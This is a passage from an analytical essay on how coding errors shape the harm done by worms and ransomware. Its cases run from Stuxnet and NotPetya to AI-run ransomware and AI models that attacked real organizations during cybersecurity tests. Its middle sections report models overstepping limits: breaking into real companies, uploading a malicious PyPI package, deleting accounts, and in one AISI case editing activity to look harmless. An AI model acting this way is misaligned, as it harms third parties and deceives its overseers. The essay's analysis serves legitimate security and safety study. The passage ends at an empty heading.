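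A more specific objection concerns the test networks. Responding to an earlier replication study by the AI safety group Palisade, offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said that such environments are "like soft jelly in many cases" (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). He still thought the research was valuable, but expected much less frightening results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

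His point also applies to the June prototype. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no antivirus software or active firewalls. On a real network, many machines would have no weakness that the model could find, and the retries that made up for the model's faulty code could get the worm detected. The 62% figure is therefore best read as what such a worm can do on an undefended network. Household devices are closer to that than company networks are, because hardly anyone monitors them and many never receive updates.

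GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When respondents assumed wide availability of AI that helps moderately skilled people write elite exploits, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimates of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

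The survey took place before Claude Mythos Preview, and its scenario is about how many people could build a worm that gets into other people's machines. Building such a worm takes a different skill from predicting what thousands of copies will do together. Morris wrote a worm that spread across the country in one night, but he badly misjudged how often copies would return to the same machine. If AI enables more people to build worms without enabling them to predict how the copies will behave, estimates based only on the damage that attackers intend will be too low.

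## Attacks that hit the wrong victims

Morris wanted his worm on the machines it slowed down, but other attacks have harmed people the attacker had no interest in. This collateral damage doesn't always come from a bug. An attacker may build in a limit that fails, or may never build one. A failed attempt to take over a machine can also break it.

### Stuxnet spread widely but attacked one place

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, found the worm in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. By late September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

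Almost none of those machines were seriously harmed, because the payload acted only if it found industrial equipment set up like the equipment at Natanz. Chevron, the oil company, found Stuxnet on its own network and reported no damage. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

The code that spread Stuxnet also had limits, but they didn't keep it in Iran. For example, an infected memory stick was supposed to infect only three computers. If each of those computers then infected one more stick, the tenth round alone would reach 3¹⁰ machines, or about 59,000. Like Morris's one-in-seven rule, the limit could have worked as written and still done little to contain the worm.

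Whether an error let Stuxnet escape is disputed. In 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that a mistake in a new version had let the worm onto an engineer's computer at Natanz, and that it escaped when he later connected the computer to the internet. Larry Constantine, a software engineering specialist, objected that this account did not fit the code, because Stuxnet spread through local networks and memory sticks, not across the open internet.

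Symantec's evidence also counts against Sanger's account. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the machines it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations in Iran. Kaspersky, another security company, later identified them as industrial firms outside Natanz. The worm therefore seems to have started outside the plant and spread into it. Those firms' ordinary dealings with customers and suppliers could have carried it abroad without any bug. Sanger's sources may have known something that left no trace in the samples, but the attackers may also have accepted a wide spread because they trusted the payload's check.

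### NotPetya had no comparable check

On June 27, 2017, attackers released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya was a wiper, malware that destroys data, though it displayed a ransom note. On the first day, Microsoft saw infections in 64 countries besides Ukraine.

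NotPetya spread mostly through companies' internal networks. The Ukrainian offices of foreign companies were often connected to headquarters abroad, and the program had no rule limiting it to computers in Ukraine. It hit the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

The usual estimate of the damage, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg of Wired in 2018. The figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, but nobody has published the method behind it. The losses that Greenberg listed for six large companies add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total would have to come from victims he did not list.

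NotPetya may have spread beyond Ukraine by mistake. Soon after the attack, researchers at ESET suggested that the attackers had underestimated how far it would go. Craig Williams of Cisco called the idea of an accident wishful thinking, and saw the attack as a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine.

ESET also found evidence that supports Williams, or at least suggests that the attackers didn't care whom they hit. Their access to M.E.Doc gave them the official registration number of each company using it, so they could have known whose network they were in. They had much of what they needed to choose their victims, but they attacked indiscriminately. The scale of the damage abroad may still have surprised them. Either way, the spreading code worked, and a better programmer would have done at least as much damage.

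### The routers that could not join a botnet

On November 27, 2016, about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's roughly 20 million fixed-line customers began losing internet, telephone or television service. Someone was using a modified version of the Mirai malware to try to add home routers to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one person.

Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, a security researcher, tested one of the affected router models and found that Mirai could not have run on it, because the router used a different operating system. The repeated attempts to connect had overloaded the router. Early news reports had often said that the malware infected the routers.

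A Deutsche Telekom spokesman said that the malware was badly programmed and that the consequences would have been much worse if it had worked. But the company's own customers would probably have been better off if the malware had succeeded in taking over their routers, because a hijacked router usually keeps working and its owner notices nothing.

The failure benefited the people the botnet would have attacked next. A month earlier, another Mirai botnet had made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach by attacking the company Dyn, which estimated that about 100,000 devices were involved. An extra 900,000 devices would have made a botnet far more powerful. Daniel Kaye, a British man who admitted the attack in a Cologne court in 2017, said a Liberian telecoms company had paid him $10,000 to build a botnet for use against a competitor. The failure probably reduced the total harm,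 but it moved some of that harm from Liberia to German households that had nothing to do with the dispute.

### Six test runs that reached real organizations

People wrote the rules that Stuxnet, NotPetya and Kaye's malware followed. An AI agent has to work out during the attack which machines belong to its target, and it can get this wrong even if all its code works.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems in six of 141,006 runs. These runs affected three organizations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

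In all six runs, the model had to find hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

In four of the runs, the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. After failing against the intended target, the model found the real company and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. A much longer assessment that Anthropic published in September shows more harm than the July account suggested. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' email addresses in bulk, read chat histories and deleted a user's account.

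In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, expecting the invented company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. Hardly anyone else had a reason to install an unknown package, which is probably why it ran on only 15 systems, compared with many thousands in the LiteLLM case.

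The remaining run involved an unreleased research model. It lost contact with its target, searched about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. Anthropic's later assessment explains that the model lost contact because the test system had automatically switched the target off after 24 hours.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of how likely such an incident is. Anthropic selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it doesn't say how many did.

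The first search also missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January 2026. That brought the total to seven runs. A wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### How the three models reacted to signs that the targets were real

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

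When Anthropic later replayed the most aggressive run and interrupted it with questions, the model's answers identified the company as real 89% of the time and claimed permission to be there 75% of the time. When asked who had given that permission, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had. It usually identified its target correctly, but it almost never checked whether it was allowed to attack it.

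Early in the run, Mythos 5 correctly wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet it had access to was fake, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that it was staged. When security scanners began to install its package, it described them as scripted characters in the exercise.

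Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized evidence of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence when it had no task to finish.

The research model at least spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then assumed the neighboring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into some of them. Much later it saw the name of a real company, classified that company as off limits and stopped.

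In July, Anthropic called this stop the behavior it most wanted to see, and cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. The September replays make the stop look more like luck. When restarted from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, there would be a 57% chance that it was still attacking after a hundred.

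Anthropic also changed details in the records to see what would make each model stop.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the systems were real | Mentioned the possibility more often but carried on about as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
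| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the named targets, just before it acted | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Continued to access the real site in 67% of replays, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Accessed it in 23% of replays, mostly just to read |
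| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | Never accessed it |
| Research model | Permission to give up if the test was broken | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

The two results for the reminder are relevant to worms that are limited only by instructions to a model. The reminder's effect fell by more than half in three turns, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. However, Anthropic added the reminder when the model was already well into the attack, so a rule given at the start might remain more effective.

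These results have other weaknesses. In the longer replays, a second Claude model made up the replies of the systems under attack, and Claude models did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts the comparisons more than the individual percentages, which seems right. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

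### Working code and the wrong target

Code with faulty scope does what its author wanted, but to somebody who should never have been a target. The Mythos 5 package had this fault: it installed, ran and collected the security company's credentials, working as the model had designed it to. Better coding could not have prevented the harm, but a bug that crashed the package would have limited it, because the company would have kept its credentials.

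Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it turned to the real company, so a more skillful model might have solved the challenge and never looked elsewhere. More skill could not have solved the research model's challenge, because somebody had switched off the machine that held the hidden text.

The fourth incident had a similar cause. The early version of Opus 4.6 made a networking mistake that cut off its own target and made the challenge impossible. It recognized this and tried to end the test, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

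With an ordinary script, a mistake like that would have ended the attack. Kaye's malware could break a router but had no way to switch to another approach. An agent that loses its target may find another, so the persistence that helps it recover from errors can also turn a harmless failure into an attack on a third party. In three of the four incidents, the model went astray when it was having trouble with its assigned task or could no longer complete it. The exception was Mythos 5, which seems to have chosen PyPI early, as a plausible route to the answer.

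Anthropic's attempt to recreate the incidents in a simulation suggests that judgment about scope doesn't come with technical skill, so the problem may not shrink as models improve. The company gave eight models a challenge that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system.

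| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |

Mythos 5 is much better at hacking than Opus 4.6, and it did harm about four times as often. The later Mythos 5.1 did harm far less often than Mythos 5 but still more often than Opus 4.6. The rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The test environment was also fake, as the models' outputs correctly stated. But these conditions applied to every model in the table, and they don't explain why the ranking by harm doesn't match the ranking by skill.

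### Whether this was an operational failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test, and alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. On this reading, the models behaved reasonably given the false information they had received about their surroundings.

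The argument has some force. A person who breaks into a building during what the organizers have called a drill is less to blame than a burglar. Anthropic's prompt was wrong, and the company says none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Realistic targets are also normal in these exercises, so a convincing website is not necessarily real.

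Outside commentators mostly accepted that containment had failed, but drew wider lessons from it. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote that "Authorising a model to attack a target does not bound where it goes." He warned that an agent testing a company's own defenses could attack the company's suppliers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler objected to drawing too narrow a lesson from Anthropic's framing, since a business using agents faces the same question about real-world consequences whatever the root cause. The software developer Simon Willison saw the testing itself as the problem, and called it "a spectacularly risky business" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

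Some of the coverage blamed the models for too much. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that, by Anthropic's account, nobody had closed off the test environment, so the models had not escaped from it.

Anthropic had revised its July interpretation by the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its own operations and two faults in the models, which reasoned toward convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September it also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said, and that the reasoning of Mythos 5 in particular had been biased toward continuing.

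The later reading is better supported. If a false belief had been the whole cause, stronger evidence against it should have changed what Mythos 5 did, but in the replays the evidence mostly changed only what the model said. Opus 4.7 did not hold the false belief, since it knew the company was real. However, Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond finding the hidden text, and none of them tried to hide what it had done. They were reckless with other people's property but did not want to harm the owners.

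The AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers is a useful comparison because its open connection was deliberate. AISI found that agents went beyond the test's scope in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. From AISI's figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

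A wrongly open connection can't explain these cases. Badly written prompts explain some of them, because they wrongly led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and overstepped anyway. When people publicly questioned one agent's malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which Anthropic did not see in its own incidents.

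AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought their safety training made that unnecessary. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state in every prompt what is in and out of bounds, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". When the statement that they had no access turned out to be false, it gave the models a reason to treat everything they found as fake. An instruction avoids that problem, but a model can still fail to follow it, so Anthropic also wants partners to check before each test that the connection is closed.

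## Which errors attackers notice and repair

Anthropic searched its own records for harm to outsiders, which led it to rewrite its test instructions. Attackers seldom have a reason to search for such harm. They mostly learn of an error when it causes problems for them, and this affects which errors remain in the next version of their code.

An error is visible if the attacker notices it because the attack fails at something they wanted, such as getting into a network. It is hidden if the attacker doesn't notice it, usually because it harms only the victim. Attackers repair visible errors, which mostly limit harm, and leave hidden ones, which often add to victims' losses. If this is right, repair removes errors that limit harm faster than errors that amplify it, and attack code tends to become more harmful as attackers revise it.

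The argument is weakest where visibility and harm don't line up in this way, as some cases from earlier attacks show.

| Effect of the error | Easy for the attacker to see | Easy for the attacker to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm | Malware that crashes before it encrypts anything | VolkLocker's master key, left in a file on the victim's computer |
| More harm | The overload that Morris noticed within hours | VECT's lost nonces |

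An error like VolkLocker's protects victims only until the attacker hears about it, so it also matters how attackers find out.

### Code Red's corrected version

The Code Red worm began infecting Microsoft web servers on July 12, 2001. Every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so newly infected machines mostly contacted computers that already had the worm or were immune to it. The worm spread slowly and did little damage.

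A corrected version appeared on July 19. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) report in *Code-Red* that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. They found the two versions identical except for how they chose addresses. They cite an estimate that recovering from Code Red and CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August, cost more than $2.6 billion.

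This is a very clear example of someone repairing an error that limited a worm's spread, but it is uncertain who repaired it. The worm's author may have noticed that it was spreading slowly. But analysts at the security company eEye had been studying the worm since July 13, and someone else could have corrected a copy.

The first version also gave administrators a week's warning, and Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on June 26, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still unpatched on July 19. When the corrected version started spreading again on August 1, it infected about 275,000 machines in a day. That was fewer than in July, probably because people had patched their servers in the meantime.

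The corrected worm had another fault. CAIDA, the internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, where Moore and his co-authors worked, reported that some routers, modems and printers crashed or restarted when the worm tried to infect them, although it could not run on them. These failures did not hurt the worm's author. The same version spread again in August, so the fault was presumably still there. The fault did more harm after July 19 because the repair had given the worm many more machines from which to attempt infections.

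### JADEPUFFER's quick repair and its lost key

An AI agent can repair an error in seconds. *JADEPUFFER* (Michael Clark, July 2026) describes what Clark's employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator behind the attack.

The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, by exploiting a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than a year. It collected passwords and other credentials there, then moved to its real target, a separate server that held the victim's production database and the settings for other software. It logged in to that database as an administrator. Sysdig doesn't know where the agent got the credentials for that login.

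The agent then created an administrator account for itself on the software that managed the settings, but its first login attempt failed. It sent a correction 31 seconds later, and 11 seconds after that the login worked. Clark considers this too fast for a person to have read the error message and written a new script. The agent made similar corrections throughout the attack, which involved more than 600 separate pieces of code. When an attempt to delete a database failed, for example, it identified the cause and tried again.

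The agent also encrypted all 1,342 configuration records on the server, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the randomly generated key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. (Sysdig saw the agent's code but not its setup, so a log on the operator's side might conceivably hold a copy of the key.) The agent revised the ransom note two minutes later to give the exact number of records, but did not check whether anyone could restore them.

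The agent could see that the login had failed, and it needed the login to continue. Losing the key produced no error message, and the records were encrypted as the agent had intended.

The lost key caused only part of the damage. The agent then deliberately deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. If there was no copy, a saved key would have restored the configuration records but not the databases.

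The ransom note may also have given the wrong payment address. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which language models have seen many times in training. It is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Clark could not tell whether the model reproduced the address from memory and the wallet belongs to a stranger, or whether the operator controls the wallet.

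The wallet seems much more likely to belong to a stranger. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible addresses of this type, so the operator could not have ended up with the documentation's example by chance and would have to be the person who already held that wallet. If the model did make the address up, the operator had good reason to fix it but might not have noticed the error, because a victim who pays the wrong person looks the same to the operator as one who refuses to pay.

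All of this comes from one company, Sysdig. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that no victim, police force or other security firm had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. The timestamps and captured code make the account credible, but they don't cover what the operator did outside Sysdig's view.

Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel objected that much of the coverage had lost sight of that operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he argues that an apparently unskilled person was still directing the model and set it to encrypt a system without making sure that it stored the keys. Walton also treats the payment address as the operator's mistake.

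His objection doesn't conflict much with Sysdig's findings, since Clark also accepts that a human can point an agent at a target. It also helps explain why the lost key went unnoticed. The agent repaired whatever stopped it completing its task, and the person who stood to lose the ransom apparently didn't check the result.

### Whether the next ransomware kept its key

Later in July the operator returned to the same Langflow server with a new program called ENCFORGE. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, linked the two attacks mainly because the ransom notes had the same contact address.

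By his analysis, ENCFORGE does keep a recoverable key. It encrypts the file-encryption key with a public key built into the program, so anyone with the matching private key could in principle restore the files, though nobody has reported a successful recovery. The new ransom note also replaces the doubtful Bitcoin address with an instruction to email for payment details.

Clark describes ENCFORGE as built to destroy AI models, and estimates that rebuilding one would cost $75,000 to $500,000. But his account of the key suggests that a victim could recover the model by paying an operator who has a working private key, so "destroy" is too strong, at least in that case.

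The agent again dealt quickly with failures it could see. When the program did not arrive where it was needed, the agent rewrote its scripts several times and found another way to deliver it in less than five and a half minutes. The agent's last check counted the files ENCFORGE had locked. The earlier attack would also have passed a check like that, because all 1,342 records were encrypted.

After the first attack, ZeroFox, another security company, judged that autonomous agents produce unreliable code that was likely to lead to broken extortion demands. ENCFORGE appeared within weeks, and its design lacks the fault that made the first demand worthless.

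It isn't clear why the operator changed how the key was handled. The operator could have learned that the key was lost from Clark's first report, which came out less than three weeks before Sysdig published its analysis of ENCFORGE. But ENCFORGE is a finished program with its own tool for making keys, so somebody may have started work on it before the report came out. Either way, the operator's next ransomware did not repeat the hidden error that had amplified harm. VECT's flaw, by contrast, was still in every version that Check Point Research examined.

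### Hidden errors that attackers did repair

In the best-documented cases where attackers repaired a hidden error after it was publicized, the error had been helping victims. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) reports that DarkSide, a professional ransomware group, introduced a mistake while opening its service to affiliates. Its ransomware began using the same keys for several victims, so a key that one victim had bought could unlock other victims' files.

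Two volunteer researchers, Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie, discovered the flaw in December 2020 and quietly looked for victims to help. On January 11, 2021, the antivirus company Bitdefender, which had found it independently, announced a free recovery tool. The next day, DarkSide said that it had fixed the problem and that up to 40% of its keys had been affected. It added, "Special thanks to BitDefender for helping fix our issues."

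DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline that May. The company shut down a pipeline that carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. ProPublica suggests that without Bitdefender's announcement, Colonial might have recovered its files for free. That is possible, but the flaw would have had to stay secret for four more months and affect Colonial's key. Wosar and Gillespie thought DarkSide might soon have found the flaw even without the announcement.

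Other groups repaired their errors just as quickly after outsiders exposed them. In 2014, the developer of the CryptoDefense ransomware released a corrected version within 24 hours of a blog post by the security company Symantec. A doctoral student published a recovery tool for the Avaddon ransomware in February 2021, and its developer announced a fix the next day, according to Vumetric's *Avaddon ransomware fixes flaw allowing free decryption* (2021). Binary Defense reports that the group also offered to compensate affiliates who had missed out on ransoms. TechRadar's *It might be impossible now to recover data from VMware ransomware attacks* reports that attackers who had encrypted VMware servers corrected their program soon after a public recovery script appeared.

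Keeping a flaw secret doesn't always prevent attackers from fixing it either. Loeb (2016) reported for IBM that researchers had been quietly using a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to help victims when its developers somehow found out and fixed it. SecurityWeek reported that the developers of Mallox fixed a similar flaw around March 2024, before the security company Avast published its recovery tool.

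Attackers can get suspicious when fewer victims pay, but a small drop is hard to see. Suppose a group attacks 20 companies and 8 would normally pay. If researchers help one in ten of those 8 avoid paying, the group can expect about 7 payments. Chance alone would often move the total by two or more in either direction, so the group couldn't tell that anyone had interfered. The drop is much easier to notice when researchers help most of the victims.

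These cases show that attackers do repair hidden errors, but mostly ones that had been costing them ransoms. This supports the argument's conclusion, although it weakens one of its premises. Once an error is made public, the attacker has a strong reason to fix it if it helps victims, but a weaker reason if it destroys data, because the concern is then that future victims may refuse to pay.

One recent operation seems to show both effects. *Деньги на бочку, а в бочке пусто* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from December, relays Check Point's analysis of the related SnowSoul and QingLong ransomware. A Chinese security company released a recovery tool for an early version of SnowSoul in November 2025. Check Point has since studied six samples and knows of no way to decrypt the files they encrypt without the criminals' private keys. Yet some of these programs can destroy an original file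 before checking that it can be restored.

This matches the argument's prediction, but the evidence is limited. Nobody has shown whether the early version already had the destructive flaws or the rewriting introduced them. Check Point found the flaws by reading the code and running the programs in a laboratory, without data from real victims. The flaws do damage only when something else goes wrong, such as an interruption.

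### Errors that survive even when attackers know

Some attackers know about an error and still fail to get rid of it. After Bitdefender released a free decryption tool for Linux.Encoder, ransomware that attacked web servers, its developers corrected the flaws that researchers had used. Bitdefender's *Third iteration of Linux ransomware still not ready for prime time* reports that the next version had infected more than 600 servers, but the company could still decrypt victims' files for free. CryptXXX's developers also changed their program to defeat a recovery tool, but Kaspersky's researchers cracked the new version too, according to Computerworld's *Researchers crack new version CryptXXX ransomware*.

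New versions can also introduce new errors. Check Point's *HYFLOCK Ransomware Evolution and Encryption Weaknesses* (2026) traces HYFLOCK through four generations and reports that victims may be able to recover some of their data. *HYFLOCK Ransomware's October Build Encrypted Only the First 4,096 Bytes* (Duggan, 2026) explains that a build from October 2026 encrypted only that much of larger files, or about 0.0004% of a one-gigabyte file. Losing so little can still make a file fail to open, so the attackers could easily believe the encryption had worked.

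Updates introduced DarkSide's reused keys, and Bisson (2019) reported for IBM that the file-damaging bug in Ryuk's recovery tool was in an updated version. Estimates of how repair affects attack code therefore have to count the errors that each version adds. If attackers add *a* errors of some kind in every new version and repair a share *r* of the existing ones, the number of those errors settles at *a*/*r*.

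Suppose each version of a program adds one visible and one hidden error, and attackers repair half of the visible errors each time but only a tenth of the hidden ones. The program will eventually have about 2 visible errors and 10 hidden ones. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the calculation shows why limiting errors keep turning up in malware even when its developers are diligent about removing them. It also shows that unequal repair matters most for programs that criminals revise for years, since new code used in a single attack still contains whatever errors the model and the attacker left in it.

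### Publishing a flaw

Defenders who find an error that lets victims recover their data have to decide whether to announce it. Wosar thinks public recovery tools have become riskier because today's ransomware groups can take one apart, see why it works and correct their code within a day. Bitdefender's DarkSide tool also damaged files in his tests. Bogdan Botezatu of Bitdefender replied that the company had tested the tool exhaustively.

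Botezatu mainly argues that most victims don't know any ransomware researchers and will hear about a tool only from the news or a web search. He also thinks attackers can discover a secret tool by posing as victims. Bitdefender helped more than a dozen DarkSide victims directly and believes many others used the tool without contacting the company. Wosar's quiet campaign against CryptoDefense cleaned at least 350 computers before Symantec published its post.

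Either position can be right, depending on how many victims are still to come. Suppose 100 companies have locked files and the group attacks 10 more each week. An announcement reaches 60% of existing victims but ends the chance to help later ones. Quiet help reaches 20% of existing and future victims for as long as the flaw stays secret. The announcement rescues 60 companies. Quiet help rescues 20 immediately and 2 more each week, so it does better only if the flaw stays secret for more than 20 weeks. If quiet help reached 40% of victims, it would do better after 5 weeks.

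Defenders can also wait until the attackers have repaired the flaw before publishing a decryption tool. Avast released its Mallox tool after the repair, so the ransomware's developers learned nothing from it that they could still use, and it worked for files encrypted in 2023 and early 2024. But some victims will pay, or delete their encrypted files, before they hear of the tool. Advising every victim to keep the encrypted files reduces that loss and reveals nothing to the attackers.

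The choice is different when an error destroys data. Telling victims not to pay saves them money immediately, and quiet help can't bring back a key that no longer exists. If the attackers then repair the error, later victims who pay can recover their data, but the ransomware may also attract more criminals, as Check Point feared with VECT. Sysdig's report on JADEPUFFER may have had similar mixed effects, if it did prompt the change in ENCFORGE. In most cases the immediate warning seems worth this risk, because without it victims may pay for nothing.

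### What better models change

Better models make fewer mistakes in each piece of code, and the best ones now complete simulated attacks that every model failed a year ago. An agent retries only the steps it detects as failed, so whether its remaining mistakes get fixed depends on what someone checks.

An attacker who states the whole goal and tests for all of it should therefore get fewer errors of both kinds. An extortionist's whole goal includes returning data to victims who pay. An extortionist who asks only for encrypted files, and then checks only how many were encrypted, will mainly get better encryption.

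Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to build a system for testing malware against security products. Sophos linked the activity to ransomware and data theft. Tests like these remove errors that would have alerted defenders, but not errors that make a victim's data impossible to restore.

A better model may meet needs that the attacker didn't state. Ransomware is meant to make money, so the attacker needs a working key to sell, and a capable model can probably infer this. Lost keys could therefore become rarer, even among careless attackers. ENCFORGE fits this explanation, but nobody has established whether a model wrote it, and a person who had read Sysdig's first report could equally have done so.

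The same reasoning suggests that attackers are less likely to fix errors that harm people they never meant to hit. Saving a decryption key helps an extortionist get paid, but Code Red's author would have gained nothing by sparing other people's printers. Improving a model's ability to work out what its user wants won't make it more likely to prevent that kind of damage, unless the user asks for it or the model has been trained to avoid harming bystanders.

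## Which attackers are held back by unreliable tools

A known or suspected bug can deter some attackers and not others. Ransomware that loses decryption keys could ruin a criminal group that has spent years convincing victims that paying will get their files back, but a vandal who only wants to destroy data would have no reason to avoid it.

### Extortionists who need victims to believe them

A company without backups will pay for a decryption key only if it expects to get its data back. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) puts the median ransom payment in its cases at $400,000 for the third quarter of 2026. For a company that would lose $1 million without its data, paying that much makes financial sense only if it thinks the key is more than 40% likely to work. Victims of a group with a long record of restoring data can easily believe that,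 so the group has a good reason to test its software.

Fewer victims pay than in the past. Nearly 80% of Coveware's third-quarter cases ended without a payment. The *Cyber Extortion Review* from Veeam, Coveware's parent company, shows the average payment rate falling from 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the security company GuidePoint negotiated for 29 clients in the third quarter and about six of them paid, compared with half of 18 a year earlier. The consultancy S-RM found the opposite. Payments rose from 14% of its cases in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to Sim, in *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out*. Each company counts the cases it worked on, so a change in its rate may only reflect a change in its clients.

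Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware, gives a much higher payment rate of 48%, but only among the 1,214 organizations whose data the attackers encrypted. As a share of all 2,158, the rate is about 27%, close to the 28% for 2025 that Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, takes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

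It is much harder to find out how often victims pay and still don't recover their data. The 48% in the Sophos survey counts organizations that paid and got data back, so one that bought a useless key and then restored its systems from backups would appear only among the backup users. At least 16% of the organizations used both a ransom payment and backups, so a purchased key often wasn't their only means of recovery. Another 2% of organizations with encrypted data, about 24, got nothing back. Even if all 24 had paid, they would be only about 4% of those who paid, but the true failure rate could be well above that because the survey doesn't separately count useless keys among backup users. The survey also doesn't show how much data each organization recovered.

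### Whether broken ransomware lowers payments overall

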